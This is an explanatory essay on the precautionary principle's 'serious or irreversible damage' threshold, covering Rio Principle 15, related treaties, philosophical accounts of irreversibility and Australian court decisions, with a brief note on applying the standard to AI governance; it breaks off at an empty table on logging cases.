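# The "serious or irreversible damage" standard of precaution and its use in AI governance

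## Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and where its wording came from

The precautionary principle is the rule that incomplete scientific proof of a harm does not by itself justify delaying protection against it. It developed in environmental law, where regulators often have to choose between acting on a suspicion and waiting for proof that may arrive after the damage. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a list of 27 principles that governments adopted at the "Earth Summit" in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its key phrase, "serious or irreversible damage", has since appeared in treaties, statutes and court judgments, and in recent years in rules for artificial intelligence.

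The first of Principle 15's two sentences says that states are to widely apply "the precautionary approach" to protect the environment, each "according to their capabilities". The second specifies what that approach requires. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

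### The parts of the text

Principle 15 applies only where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It sets no probability for a threat and gives no test for distinguishing one from a mere worry.

The precautionary rule in Principle 15 applies only where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". Because the wording uses "or", either kind of damage is enough. If it used "and", a grave but repairable harm would not qualify. The declaration does not define "irreversible", and later legal texts differ on what the word means.

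"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers any evidence short of full certainty and sets no minimum. It applies to a hazard that nearly every specialist accepts and to one that rests on a single ambiguous study. Read literally, it would also cover pure conjecture, so courts applying precaution have had to work out a minimum of evidence for themselves.

The measures must also be "cost-effective". To economists, this means that they achieve their aim at the lowest cost, which is less demanding than requiring their benefits to exceed their costs. States apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor country with few inspectors and laboratories need not do what a rich one does.

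Together, these parts of Principle 15 rule out only one reason for inaction, the lack of full scientific certainty. Suppose there is some evidence that a pesticide is wiping out a species of bee. A government cannot justify waiting by saying that the science is not settled. It can still object that a ban would cost far more than an equally protective limit on spraying, or that it has nobody to enforce a ban. The text also does not say which measure a government should choose. Different governments could ban the pesticide, restrict it, make the manufacturer test it or pay for monitoring, and all would be following the text.

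### From Vorsorge to Rio

Most accounts start in West Germany with the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, roughly "care taken in advance". *The Precautionary Principle* (Danish Environmental Protection Agency, 1998) dates the principle's first appearance in connection with legislation to 1976. According to the German text it quotes, policy should not only ward off imminent hazards and repair damage but also ensure that "natural resources are protected and demands on them are made with care". This text sets no threshold of damage and doesn't mention scientific doubt, so it is closer to a call for careful resource management than to a rule about evidence. Federal guidelines introduced doubt in 1986. According to the same agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries*, they distinguished identifiable risks from risks not yet proven and called on authorities to act on both.

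*The Precautionary Principle* (Pinto-Bazurco, 2020) instead places the principle's origin in Sweden, following the legal scholars Beyerlin and Marauhn. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 put the burden of proof for environmentally hazardous activities on whoever carried them out, and the mere risk of a hazard allowed the authorities to intervene or even impose a ban. The Swedish and German accounts can both be right, since Sweden seems to have had a working rule first and Germany supplied the name. Neither account explains the words "serious or irreversible", which came from international conferences.

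Irreversibility had a prominent place in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). Paragraph 11 of the Charter sorts activities by the harm they might do and attaches a different consequence to each sort:

- People must avoid activities "likely to cause irreversible damage to nature".
- Activities likely to pose a "significant risk" need an exhaustive examination first. Their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood", the activities should not go ahead.
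- Activities that may merely disturb nature need an assessment of their consequences and planning to keep the harm small.

The World Charter for Nature differs from Principle 15. It calls for avoiding activities likely to cause irreversible damage, without weighing their benefits. Uncertainty comes in under its rule on significant risk, where it counts against the activity. The General Assembly adopted the Charter by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The United States cast the vote against it (Sands and Galizzi, 2012, *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*).

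Meanwhile, the countries around the North Sea were developing a rule about acting before harm was proven. At their first conference, in Bremen in 1984, they observed that marine damage "can be irreversible or remediable only at considerable expense and over long periods", and concluded that coastal states must not wait for proof of harmful effects before acting. The passage, reprinted by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, gives a reason that the later formula leaves out, which is that the proof may consist of damage nobody can repair. The second conference, in London in 1987, accepted that controls on the most dangerous substances might have to come before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. But both texts dealt with marine pollution, mostly by substances that were persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things.

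The general formula appeared in May 1990, in a declaration by ministers from 34 European and North American countries who met in Bergen, Norway. Paragraph 7, included in the Parliament of Australia's *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), refers to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and "lack of full scientific certainty", the wording that Rio later made famous. Unlike Principle 15, it does not use the term "cost-effective" or mention capabilities. The ministers also wrote that policies "must be based on the precautionary principle".

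*The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (Wirth, 1995) describes the qualifications that governments added within months. In July 1990 the leaders of the seven major industrialised nations, meeting in Houston, agreed that uncertainty was no excuse to postpone "actions which are justified in their own right". Their version applied only to irreversible damage and required very little, since an action justified in its own right does not depend on a precautionary rule. In November 1990 ministers at the Second World Climate Conference returned to the Bergen wording and added "cost-effective" before "measures". Apart from a "should" where Rio has "shall", the result is nearly the same as the second sentence of Principle 15.

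The last changes came in the negotiations for Rio. Governments had planned an "Earth Charter", but the developing countries' negotiating bloc, the Group of 77, rejected a draft that in its view put environment above development. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, describes weeks of procedural manoeuvring in New York in the spring of 1992, which ended only when the chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, forced a decision. According to Wirth, representatives of seven industrialised and seven developing countries then settled the final text in private. The conference adopted it unchanged, although the United States and others recorded their own interpretations of some principles. European negotiators tried and failed to have precaution called a "principle", so the declaration uses "precautionary approach", a term that some governments prefer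 because they think it carries less legal weight. The words "according to their capabilities" appear in none of the models for Principle 15, and Wirth attributes them to the summit's concern with equity between rich and poor countries.

He judges the result "less forward-looking than many of its predecessors", and the drafts mostly support this. Between Bergen and Rio, the negotiators added a cost condition and a capabilities condition, and dropped the word "principle". However, they strengthened the rule that uncertainty "should not" serve as a reason for delay by changing "should not" to "shall not".

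### Treaties that kept the trigger and texts that changed it

The two treaties opened for signature at the same summit handle the formula differently. Article 3(3) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the UNFCCC secretariat publishes as *Full Text of the Convention*, keeps "serious or irreversible damage" word for word. It goes further than Rio in one respect, by first stating that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. Under a separate clause, parties are to take into account that climate policies should be cost-effective, so as to secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, whereas the convention treats cost as a consideration in choosing among measures, which leaves more room to argue that an expensive measure is still covered.

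The preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity refers to a threat of "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" rather than "serious or irreversible" damage, and it has no cost condition. The change makes some sense for biodiversity. Extinction is irreversible, but a population can shrink badly and recover, and "significant reduction" covers that case without an argument about whether the decline is permanent.

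Eight years later the parties to that convention negotiated the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which are roughly genetically modified organisms that can reproduce or pass on genetic material (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000). Article 1 cites Principle 15, but the working provisions, Articles 10(6) and 11(8), don't require a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". They say that scientific uncertainty about the extent of an organism's "potential adverse effects" "shall not prevent" the importing country from taking a decision, "as appropriate", to avoid or minimise those effects. This threshold is lower than Rio's, but the provisions permit precaution rather than require it, so the importing country may either refuse or approve the organism. An exporting country can ask for a review of the decision when new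 scientific information becomes available.

Regional marine treaties, also from 1992, set a low threshold for precaution and make it mandatory. Under the convention for the North-East Atlantic, reprinted by the Parliament of Australia, parties "shall apply" the precautionary principle and take preventive measures when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that a substance may create hazards, harm marine life or damage amenities.

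Groups outside government both narrowed and broadened the formula. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, a 1995 position paper by CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, described precaution as applying to threats of "serious and irreversible damage". Replacing "or" with "and" means the damage must be both, which excludes harm that is serious but reversible. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others produced a broader version at the Wingspread conference centre in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network (1998), the advocacy group that convened the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*. Under that statement, people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The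 statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it does not make cost a consideration.

| Text | Trigger | Cost condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen Declaration, 1990 | Serious or irreversible damage | None | Uncertainty should not delay measures |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Only cost-effective measures count | Uncertainty shall not delay measures |
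| Climate convention, Article 3(3), 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Separate clause on cost | Parties should take measures; uncertainty should not delay them |
| Biodiversity convention, preamble, 1992 | Significant reduction or loss of biodiversity | None | Uncertainty should not delay measures |
| Cartagena Protocol, Articles 10(6) and 11(8), 2000 | Potential adverse effects | None | Importing country may decide despite uncertainty |
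| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm | None | People should take measures; proponent bears burden of proof |

### Weak and strong precaution

Writers often sort statements of precaution into weak and strong versions. Under a weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, but the decision about what to do stays open. Under a strong version, an uncertain threat is enough to require action, or the activity must stop until its proponent has shown it to be safe. Principle 15 is weak, while the Wingspread statement is strong. The World Charter's rule that poorly understood activities carrying significant risk should not proceed is also strong, so the strong version is not a late invention by campaigners.

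The labels hide some variety, since a text can be demanding in one respect and lax in another, as the Cartagena Protocol is. They also explain a common confusion. Pinto-Bazurco and Bándi, in his *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 15*, both write that the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. Nothing in the text of Principle 15 does this, though the Swedish statute and Wingspread do. So does present German law as described by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, which says that once there are plausible or serious indications of a risk, whoever causes it has to refute them.

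Weak precaution counters a kind of argument that influential people made at the time, though it can look empty because hardly anyone demands complete certainty before acting on anything. Wirth treats precaution as a counterweight to "wait and see" policies, and cites a 1991 article on global warming by the White House counsel and a colleague that stressed scientific uncertainty. Even a weak rule has some use against a government inclined to wait, because the government must then defend delay on other grounds.

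Strong precaution is hard to apply because protective measures can also cause harm. Japan shut most of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Pinto-Bazurco reports that, according to critics, the country then imported fossil fuels, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions. A rule that calls for precaution against any threat of harm seems to rule out both running the reactors and closing them. Limiting the rule to serious or irreversible damage makes such conflicts less common, but does not eliminate them, since climate change would also meet that threshold.

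### Declarations, treaties, custom and general principles

How strongly this wording binds a government depends on the type of document it appears in. A declaration such as Rio is soft law, in which governments state what they intend or think right, and no state breaks a legal obligation merely by ignoring it. Wirth explains that soft law still matters because it can set standards of good practice that governments later write into treaties or that become customary law. A treaty binds the states that join it, but how firmly depends on its wording. The "should" in Article 3(3) of the climate convention commits a party to less than "shall" would, and a preamble guides the interpretation of a treaty without creating duties of its own.

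Customary international law arises from general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. It binds even states that never signed anything, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, on preventing damage to other states' environments, has this status, for which Handl cites the International Court of Justice. Whether precaution also has it is still disputed. General principles of law are ideas so common to national legal systems that international courts may draw on them where treaties and custom give no answer. The word "principle" in "precautionary principle" does not establish that precaution is a general principle of law.

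None of these sources by itself extends Principle 15 to AI, because the principle's opening and closing words limit it to the environment. People borrowed the phrase because the problem looked similar. Developers cannot find out everything a model will be able to do before they release it, because their tests cover only a sample of tasks and users later combine the model with tools and methods that nobody tested. Some of the effects may also be impossible to undo. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, it cannot recall the copies. Anyone who applies the phrase to AI still has to decide whether Rio's conditions on cost and capability also apply.

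## What makes damage serious or irreversible

Principle 15 does not define "serious" or "irreversible", so this section starts with their ordinary meanings. Serious damage is large or grave, such as damage that kills people or ruins something many people depend on. Irreversible damage cannot be undone or, in a looser sense, cannot be undone soon enough or cheaply enough to matter. The size of a loss does not determine whether it can be undone, so a regulator has to assess seriousness and irreversibility separately.

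### Four cases

If an obscure beetle species found only in one valley dies out, the loss is irreversible, but people will disagree about whether it is serious. The beetle may have been of no use to anyone and had hardly any effect on the rest of the valley, but some people would still regard its extinction as grave. More research on the beetle might not settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ over what a species is worth.

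Suppose an oil spill kills tens of thousands of seabirds and closes a fishery, but fifteen years later the birds and fish are as numerous as before. The damage was serious but largely reversible, since the populations recovered even though the birds that died could not be brought back. Recovery from a real spill may be less complete.

Felling one old oak is irreversible, because a sapling would need centuries to replace it, but the harm is usually minor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same point about wisdom teeth in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Losing one is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. A human death is both serious and irreversible. San Francisco's precautionary ordinance, which Sunstein quotes, applies nearly the same formula as Principle 15 to damage "to people or nature".

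Neither seriousness nor irreversibility implies the other, although permanence usually makes a loss worse. Pollution that kills 200 people does more serious harm than pollution that makes 200 people ill, which is why Sunstein considers treating irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier" of the size of a harm. Australian courts later listed reversibility among the factors for judging seriousness. But if irreversibility were only an amplifier, the words "or irreversible" would add almost nothing to Principle 15, since any permanent loss big enough to matter would already be serious. Those words broaden the standard only if some irreversible damage qualifies without being serious.

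### The objection that everything is irreversible

The main difficulty with the word is that, taken strictly, it applies to every event. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Time runs in one direction, so nobody can make a past event not have happened.
2. If "irreversible" means that nobody can make the event not have happened, every event is irreversible.
3. A legal condition that every event meets is useless for telling events apart.
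4. The word therefore needs a limit, meaning some standard for when people have undone damage well enough.
5. Every such limit depends on a judgment about what matters, such as how long is too long to wait or what will do as a replacement.
6. A finding that damage is irreversible is therefore never purely factual.

Sunstein's examples of the first two steps are deliberately trivial. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never get the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, its oil can never be used during those five years. He concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If a government builds a highway in May, it can never go back and use the land differently that month, but it can remove the highway later.

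In *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, Pols and Romijn (2017) point out that one can also argue that no change is irreversible, because people could in principle undo its effects with enough time, energy and resources. Without a limit, then, the word covers every change if it refers to the event itself and none if it refers to the event's effects.

The second step is the weakest, because people who speak of reversing damage usually mean restoring a condition, not cancelling an event. If a factory poisons a river in 1990 and the river is clean and full of fish in 2000, the damage was reversible, even though the poisoning still happened. In this sense, plenty of damage is reversible, and the word does distinguish some events from others. The fourth and fifth steps still hold, because the river in 2000 is not exactly as it was in 1989, and someone has to decide whether it is close enough.

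### Where to put the limit

Time can limit what counts as irreversible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, changed its definition of irreversibility between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces both versions. Under the fifth report's definition, a changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. Under the sixth report's definition, natural recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

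If a forest burns down in a week and grows back in eighty years, the earlier comparison, between recovery time and the time the damage took, would by itself make the damage irreversible. Under the later comparison, between recovery time and the period of interest, the damage is irreversible if that period is a decade and reversible if it is a century. Scientists can estimate the recovery time, but the period of interest has to be chosen on other grounds. According to Buhr and colleagues, two influential studies of climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which a change drives itself) distinguish a "political time horizon" of under a hundred years from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

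Both IPCC definitions count only natural recovery. This suits ice sheets better than a polluted lake, which people might restore in two years when nature would take two centuries. If human effort is included, the limit on what counts as reversible has to depend partly on cost, and not everyone can afford the same repair. Pols and Romijn therefore treat reversibility as relative to the people who suffer the change. It does not help villagers who lose their fertile soil that the soil will re-form on a geological timescale, or that a richer country could afford to replace it. Reversibility can also change over time for the same people, since a community that has just suffered a financial setback may be unable to repair damage that it could have repaired a year earlier.

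On this view, poverty makes more damage irreversible for a community, so more threats fall under the precautionary rule in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. But states are to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so poverty also reduces what the rule requires of a poor state.

Deciding whether damage has been reversed requires a value judgment about which features of the earlier condition must return. In the oil-spill case, the coast has recovered if only the number of birds matters, but not if each individual bird does. An irreversible change must also be for the worse to count as damage. Pols and Romijn give education as an example of an irreversible change that benefits people, and Sunstein notes that a tiny permanent shift in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did little harm.

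The last limit is whether a substitute is available. Pols and Romijn give the example of someone who breaks your snail tongs and buys you new ones. You do not have your old tongs back, but the new ones do the same job. The European Union's "No Net Loss" initiative applies similar reasoning to nature, letting developers destroy an ecosystem if they offset the loss of biodiversity elsewhere. This reasoning works only for things that people value solely for what they do. A community values a sacred grove or an ancestral burial site for itself, so no new grove or graveyard can replace it. Engineers and ecologists cannot tell whether a wood is valued in this way without asking the people who care about it.

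### Whether a value judgment spoils the word

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) examines how writers on precaution and sustainable development use the term, and distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. For each, he identifies what kind of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The distinction matters because calling damage "irreversible" can lend a policy argument the authority of physics. In thermodynamics, as Buhr and colleagues explain, irreversibility is a neutral property of nearly all real processes and is closely linked to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. In environmental research, by contrast, they find that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel" or "brave".

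They also looked at how carefully scientists use the term "irreversible". From 14,705 database records, they selected 91 articles, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive part. Of these, 74.7% did not define the term. Some of the definitions they found are far from ordinary usage. In one, a system past a tipping point has changed irreversibly if it fails to recover when the pressure on it returns to its earlier level, even if a larger reduction would bring it back. Another article used the phrase "permanently irreversible" to distinguish one kind of irreversible change from another. A judge or regulator therefore cannot assume that damage described as "irreversible" in a scientific paper is permanent. The review covered research on human-caused environmental change and excluded work centred on human well-being, so its figures do not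 describe how lawyers or economists use the term.

Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, build on Manson's work to argue that every form of the principle is vague and ambiguous. This is hard to dispute as a description of Principle 15, but it is weaker as a reason to give up the word "irreversible". "Serious", "reasonable" and "excessive" also involve value judgments, and legislators make such words less vague by defining them, as courts do by setting precedents. A statute could say that damage is irreversible if the affected population cannot restore the resource within thirty years at a stated cost. People would argue about the thirty years, which is the right thing to argue about. Buhr and colleagues similarly recommend that scientists state the timescale and area they have in mind.

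Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility "categorical" when no return is possible at all. Extinction is their clearest example, though they add that proponents of "de-extinction", the attempt to recreate lost species by technical means, claim to be able to overcome it. Their other examples include severe water pollution, which seems out of place because whether anyone can clean polluted water depends on the pollutant and the budget.

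### Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein accepts that the literal sense of "irreversible" is unhelpful and argues that environmentalists are best understood as meaning two other things by it. His essay builds on his 2006 article "Irreversible and Catastrophic".

The first idea comes from economics, where an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back. Spending on an advertising campaign is irreversible in this sense, unlike a bank deposit. Applied to the environment, this idea gives one reason why irreversibility matters, which is that it can be worth paying now to keep options open when regulators expect to know more later.

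The economic definition of irreversibility is fairly precise, but it also covers the cost of protection. A company that fits filters to its chimneys cannot recover the money if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Sunstein writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", a point related to his better-known claim that precaution paralyses. Under this definition, showing that a loss is irreversible is not enough to decide whether to take a precaution. Regulators also have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses from acting and from not acting.

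One possible reply is that the two losses differ in kind, because other money can replace what was spent on filters but no other species can replace the beetle. This is close to Sunstein's second idea, which comes from environmental ethics. When people call the loss of a species or a wild river irreversible, they mean that it was unique and that they did not value it on the same scale as money. An artificial watercourse might carry the same water and still not replace the river, because people also valued the river's origin and history. Sunstein adds that such things are not infinitely valuable, since people regularly make trade-offs, paying a certain amount to protect an endangered animal and no more.

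The second idea explains much of why people mind some permanent losses and not others. It works less well as a definition, because being unique and being permanently lost are separate properties. A stolen Vermeer is unique but may be recovered, while a brick ground to dust is gone for good even though any other brick can replace it. Sunstein concedes that this conception is difficult to put into practice and does not lead to any particular version of a precautionary rule.

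Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, answers the objection that everything is irreversible and argues only that there are reasons to avoid *some* irreversible losses. His reasons include keeping options open, people's interest in preserving certain goods beyond their own lifetimes, and possible duties to future generations. These reasons apply far more readily to the beetle than to the wisdom tooth. They do not follow from irreversibility alone, so a rule that relies on the word "irreversible" needs some other way to exclude losses like the wisdom tooth.

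### Irreparable, irremediable, catastrophic and long-lasting

Legal and policy texts use several other words as if they meant the same as "irreversible". "Long-lasting" is the easiest to distinguish from it. A dam may keep salmon out of a river for seventy years because nobody removes it, and the salmon may return soon after someone does.

Before issuing an urgent order, courts ask whether the claimant will suffer "irreparable" harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not make good. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), which Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court said that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, and that such injury is "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". This combines permanence, long duration and the inadequacy of money, which do not always occur together. A shop that loses its customers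 during an unlawful closure may win them back within a year, so the harm is reversible, yet a court may call it irreparable because nobody can calculate the lost trade. If a trespasser fells a plantation tree, the loss of that tree is permanent, but its market price may compensate the owner in full. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) allows for some of this looseness. It counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, if what can be done is not enough, or if outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

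The term "irremediable" comes from a different field, business and human rights. Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (United Nations, 2011), companies should judge how severe a human rights impact is by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale means gravity, and scope means the number of people affected. The United Nations' interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines irremediability as "any limits on the ability to restore those affected" to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one.

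Irremediability differs from environmental irreversibility in two ways. It concerns whether people can be restored to their earlier position, and an equivalent position is enough. If a reservoir permanently floods a village, the harm to the families may still be remediable if they receive land and homes as good as those they lost. A factory that employs ten-year-olds can end the practice tomorrow, but the harm from their missed years of schooling may be irremediable. The phrase "any limits" also makes irremediability a matter of degree. Some AI companies have since adopted the word "irremediable" in their safety frameworks, usually for harm that has no feasible remedy once it has happened.

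Catastrophic harm is extremely serious, whether or not it is permanent. A banking collapse can be catastrophic for a country even if the country fully recovers within fifteen years. But most catastrophes cause some irreversible harm, because they kill people. Sunstein observes that if irreversibility mattered only because it made harm more serious, a precautionary principle for irreversible harm would be part of one for catastrophic harm, "or at least" for significant harm. That principle would not cover the beetle's extinction unless the extinction counted as significant for some other reason.

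### Alternative and cumulative tests

Damage meets the test in Principle 15 if it is either serious or irreversible, but it must be both to meet the European chemical industry's version. According to Sunstein, the American test for urgent orders also requires harm to be both serious and irreparable. The table applies the "or" test and the "and" test to the four cases and to a trivial fifth, a football pitch that recovers from a muddy match within weeks.

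| Invented harm | Serious? | Irreversible? | "Serious or irreversible" | "Serious and irreversible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure beetle dies out | Disputed | Yes | Met | Depends on the dispute |
| Oil spill; coast recovers in 15 years | Yes | No | Met | Not met |
| Someone fells one old oak | No | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Pollution kills a person | Yes | Yes | Met | Met |
| Football match churns up a pitch | No | No | Not met | Not met |

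Each test has an implausible result. Under the cumulative test, a government could cite scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing about a threatened oil spill if the coast would eventually recover. Under the alternative test, the precautionary rule applies even to the irreversible loss of a single oak. Principle 15 makes this second result less of a problem, because it calls only for cost-effective measures and few measures would be worth taking for one tree. A court could also hold that trivial losses are not "damage", which would restore a minimum level of seriousness, though a lower one than "serious" requires.

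The alternative test has an advantage in the beetle's case because a regulator can apply it without deciding what an obscure species is worth. The permanence of the loss is enough. Under the cumulative test, the regulator has to settle the dispute about value first.

The definition of "irreversible" affects what both tests cover. If every loss is irreversible, as in the strict argument, "serious or irreversible" covers all damage and "serious and irreversible" covers all serious damage. If no loss is irreversible, because people could in principle undo anything, "serious or irreversible" covers only serious damage and "serious and irreversible" covers nothing. Less extreme definitions also change the result. If the limit for recovery is ten years rather than twenty, the oil spill becomes irreversible and meets both tests.

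## Irreversibility as a threshold: the Australian courts' test

Australian statutes repeat much of the Rio wording, so judges there have had to decide what satisfies it. Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, gave the fullest account in *Telstra Corporation Ltd v Hornsby Shire Council*, decided in March 2006.

The telephone company Telstra wanted to improve poor mobile coverage in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney, by putting two antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. The club agreed and council officers recommended approval. But residents feared that radiation from the antennas would harm their health, and the council refused permission. Telstra appealed. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere 2006) explains that the court in such an appeal decides afresh in the council's place. The court accepted evidence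 from Telstra's side and from a court-appointed expert that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on objectors who were not experts and who argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle whether or not the antennas complied with Australian standards.

The planning statute required decision-makers to consider "the public interest", and Preston held that this included the precautionary principle. A 1991 New South Wales statute defines the principle in nearly the same words as Principle 15 but leaves out "cost-effective" and "according to their capabilities". It adds that decision-makers should carefully try to avoid serious or irreversible damage "wherever practicable" and assess the "risk-weighted consequences" of their options.

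### The two conditions

Preston held that the precautionary principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. He called these conditions "cumulative", but the first is met if the threatened damage is either serious or irreversible.

Since the first condition is about threats, the damage need not have happened yet. Indirect and long-term threats count, and so does the combined effect of many small decisions. To judge whether the damage would be serious or irreversible, Preston listed factors that a decision-maker might consider:

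- how large an area the threat covers, from local to international
- how large the effects on nature and people could be
- how much people value the threatened environment
- when the effects would come and how long they would last
- how complex and interconnected they are
- whether there are available and acceptable means of managing them
- how worried the public is, and whether evidence supports the worry
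- whether the effects are reversible and, if so, how long reversing them would take and how difficult and expensive it would be

The threat also needs scientific support. Preston used a test of "reasonable scientific plausibility" from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. It requires scientific data that make it reasonable to envisage the harm, though scientists need not agree. A purely theoretical risk can qualify if it comes from a rigorously formulated hypothesis that a minority of scientists support. Speculation does not qualify, and EU law excludes "hypothetical" risks on similar grounds.

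The second condition would be meaningless if read literally, because nobody is ever fully certain about a threat to the environment. Preston therefore required considerable uncertainty. If scientists can establish what causes the damage and calculate its probability, the threat falls outside the precautionary principle, and authorities should deal with it with ordinary preventive measures. The relevant considerations are how much evidence of harm there is, what kind of uncertainty surrounds it, and whether more research could reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time.

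How much uncertainty the principle requires also depends on the damage. In *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, a lecture on the case law, Preston (2017) writes that graver damage calls for less uncertainty. His examples seem to contradict this, because he pairs "serious or irreversible" damage with a threat that is "highly uncertain" and lesser damage with one that is "highly certain". The examples make sense if the rule is that the graver the possible damage, the less a decision-maker has to know about it before taking precautions.

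### The burden of proof and proportionate measures

Once both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the serious or irreversible damage will happen unless the developer shows that the threat does not exist or is negligible. Principle 15 contains no such rule. Preston justified the shift by the purpose of precaution, which is to act before anyone has proved cause and effect, because by the time someone has, it may be too late or too costly to change course.

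The shift affects only the question of environmental damage. A decision-maker who must assume the damage will occur may still approve the project, because the principle does not give that damage overriding weight against social and economic considerations.

Precautionary measures must be proportionate. More precaution is appropriate when the threat is more serious and more uncertain. However, Preston rejected zero risk as a goal. He also required decision-makers to consider the cost of each increase in precaution, which restores part of the cost condition that the statute omits. One proportionate measure is "adaptive management", in which a project starts small and expands only as monitoring reduces the uncertainty.

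The assumption of damage is hard to reconcile with the instruction to weigh consequences by risk. If a quarry has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a rare wetland, a decision-maker weighing by risk counts a tenth of the loss, while one who assumes the damage counts all of it. The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel, whose 2007 article Preston discusses in his lecture, calls the assumption "overly stark" and would have decision-makers compare the options by their risks instead. Preston replies that the developer has to show only that the risk is negligible, and that the damage can still be outweighed. He also asks what the principle would achieve if nothing followed from triggering it. This last reply is weaker, because a duty to compare options by their risks would itself follow from triggering the principle, and people often weigh uncertain losses without treating them as certain.

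None of this affected the result in Cheltenham, because the first condition failed. The emissions were well within the public health and safety standard, and there was no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Preston gave little weight to the residents' fears because they had no reasonable basis in evidence. The court allowed the appeal and granted consent subject to conditions, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary.

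### What is left for "or" to do

The statute's wording makes irreversible damage one of the two kinds that satisfy the first condition of the Telstra test, and reversibility is also one of the factors for judging the damage. Preston gave a single list of factors for "seriousness or irreversibility" and did not say which apply to which word.

If irreversibility is a separate trigger, felling one old oak satisfies the first condition. If it is one factor in an overall judgment, felling the oak probably does not, since the damage is local and small. The second reading fits the list better because Preston asked how long reversal would take and how much it would cost. Those are matters of degree, whereas a separate trigger would require a yes-or-no answer.

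This reading excludes trivial losses, but it brings back the dispute about what the obscure beetle is worth, which the alternative test avoided. A regulator using Preston's list has to consider how much people value the threatened environment.

The word "or" still matters for serious damage that can be reversed. According to Mondaq's *Rozen v Macedon Ranges Shire Council*, the Supreme Court of Victoria confirmed in 2010 that a risk of serious damage meets the threshold even if the damage is reversible. The case concerned development in a drinking-water catchment. It is harder to say whether irreversible damage meets the threshold if it is not serious. Australia's best-known forestry cases do not settle this, because the loss of a threatened species would be both serious and irreversible.

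### Threatened species and logging

The Telstra test became important in disputes over logging in Victoria, where a code of practice required the state-owned timber company, VicForests, to apply the precautionary principle to biodiversity. In *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), a conservation group asked the Supreme Court of Victoria to stop the company from logging four areas of old-growth forest at Brown Mountain.

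Justice Osborn adopted Preston's analysis. The group argued that the two conditions were "integral components" of the principle and not preconditions, but Osborn held that the group had to prove both before the burden could shift. He required only a low probability of harm. Borrowing from a High Court case on negligence, he held that a remote risk can still be real if it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". A South Australian court had earlier applied a more demanding test, taking "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability.

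He rejected the general claim that VicForests breached the principle by logging old-growth forest without surveying it first. The evidence showed that such surveys were "highly desirable", as did government documents, but the group had to show a particular threat and a proportionate response to it. He therefore considered each species separately.

| Species or feature | Finding on precaution | Result |
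|---|---|---|
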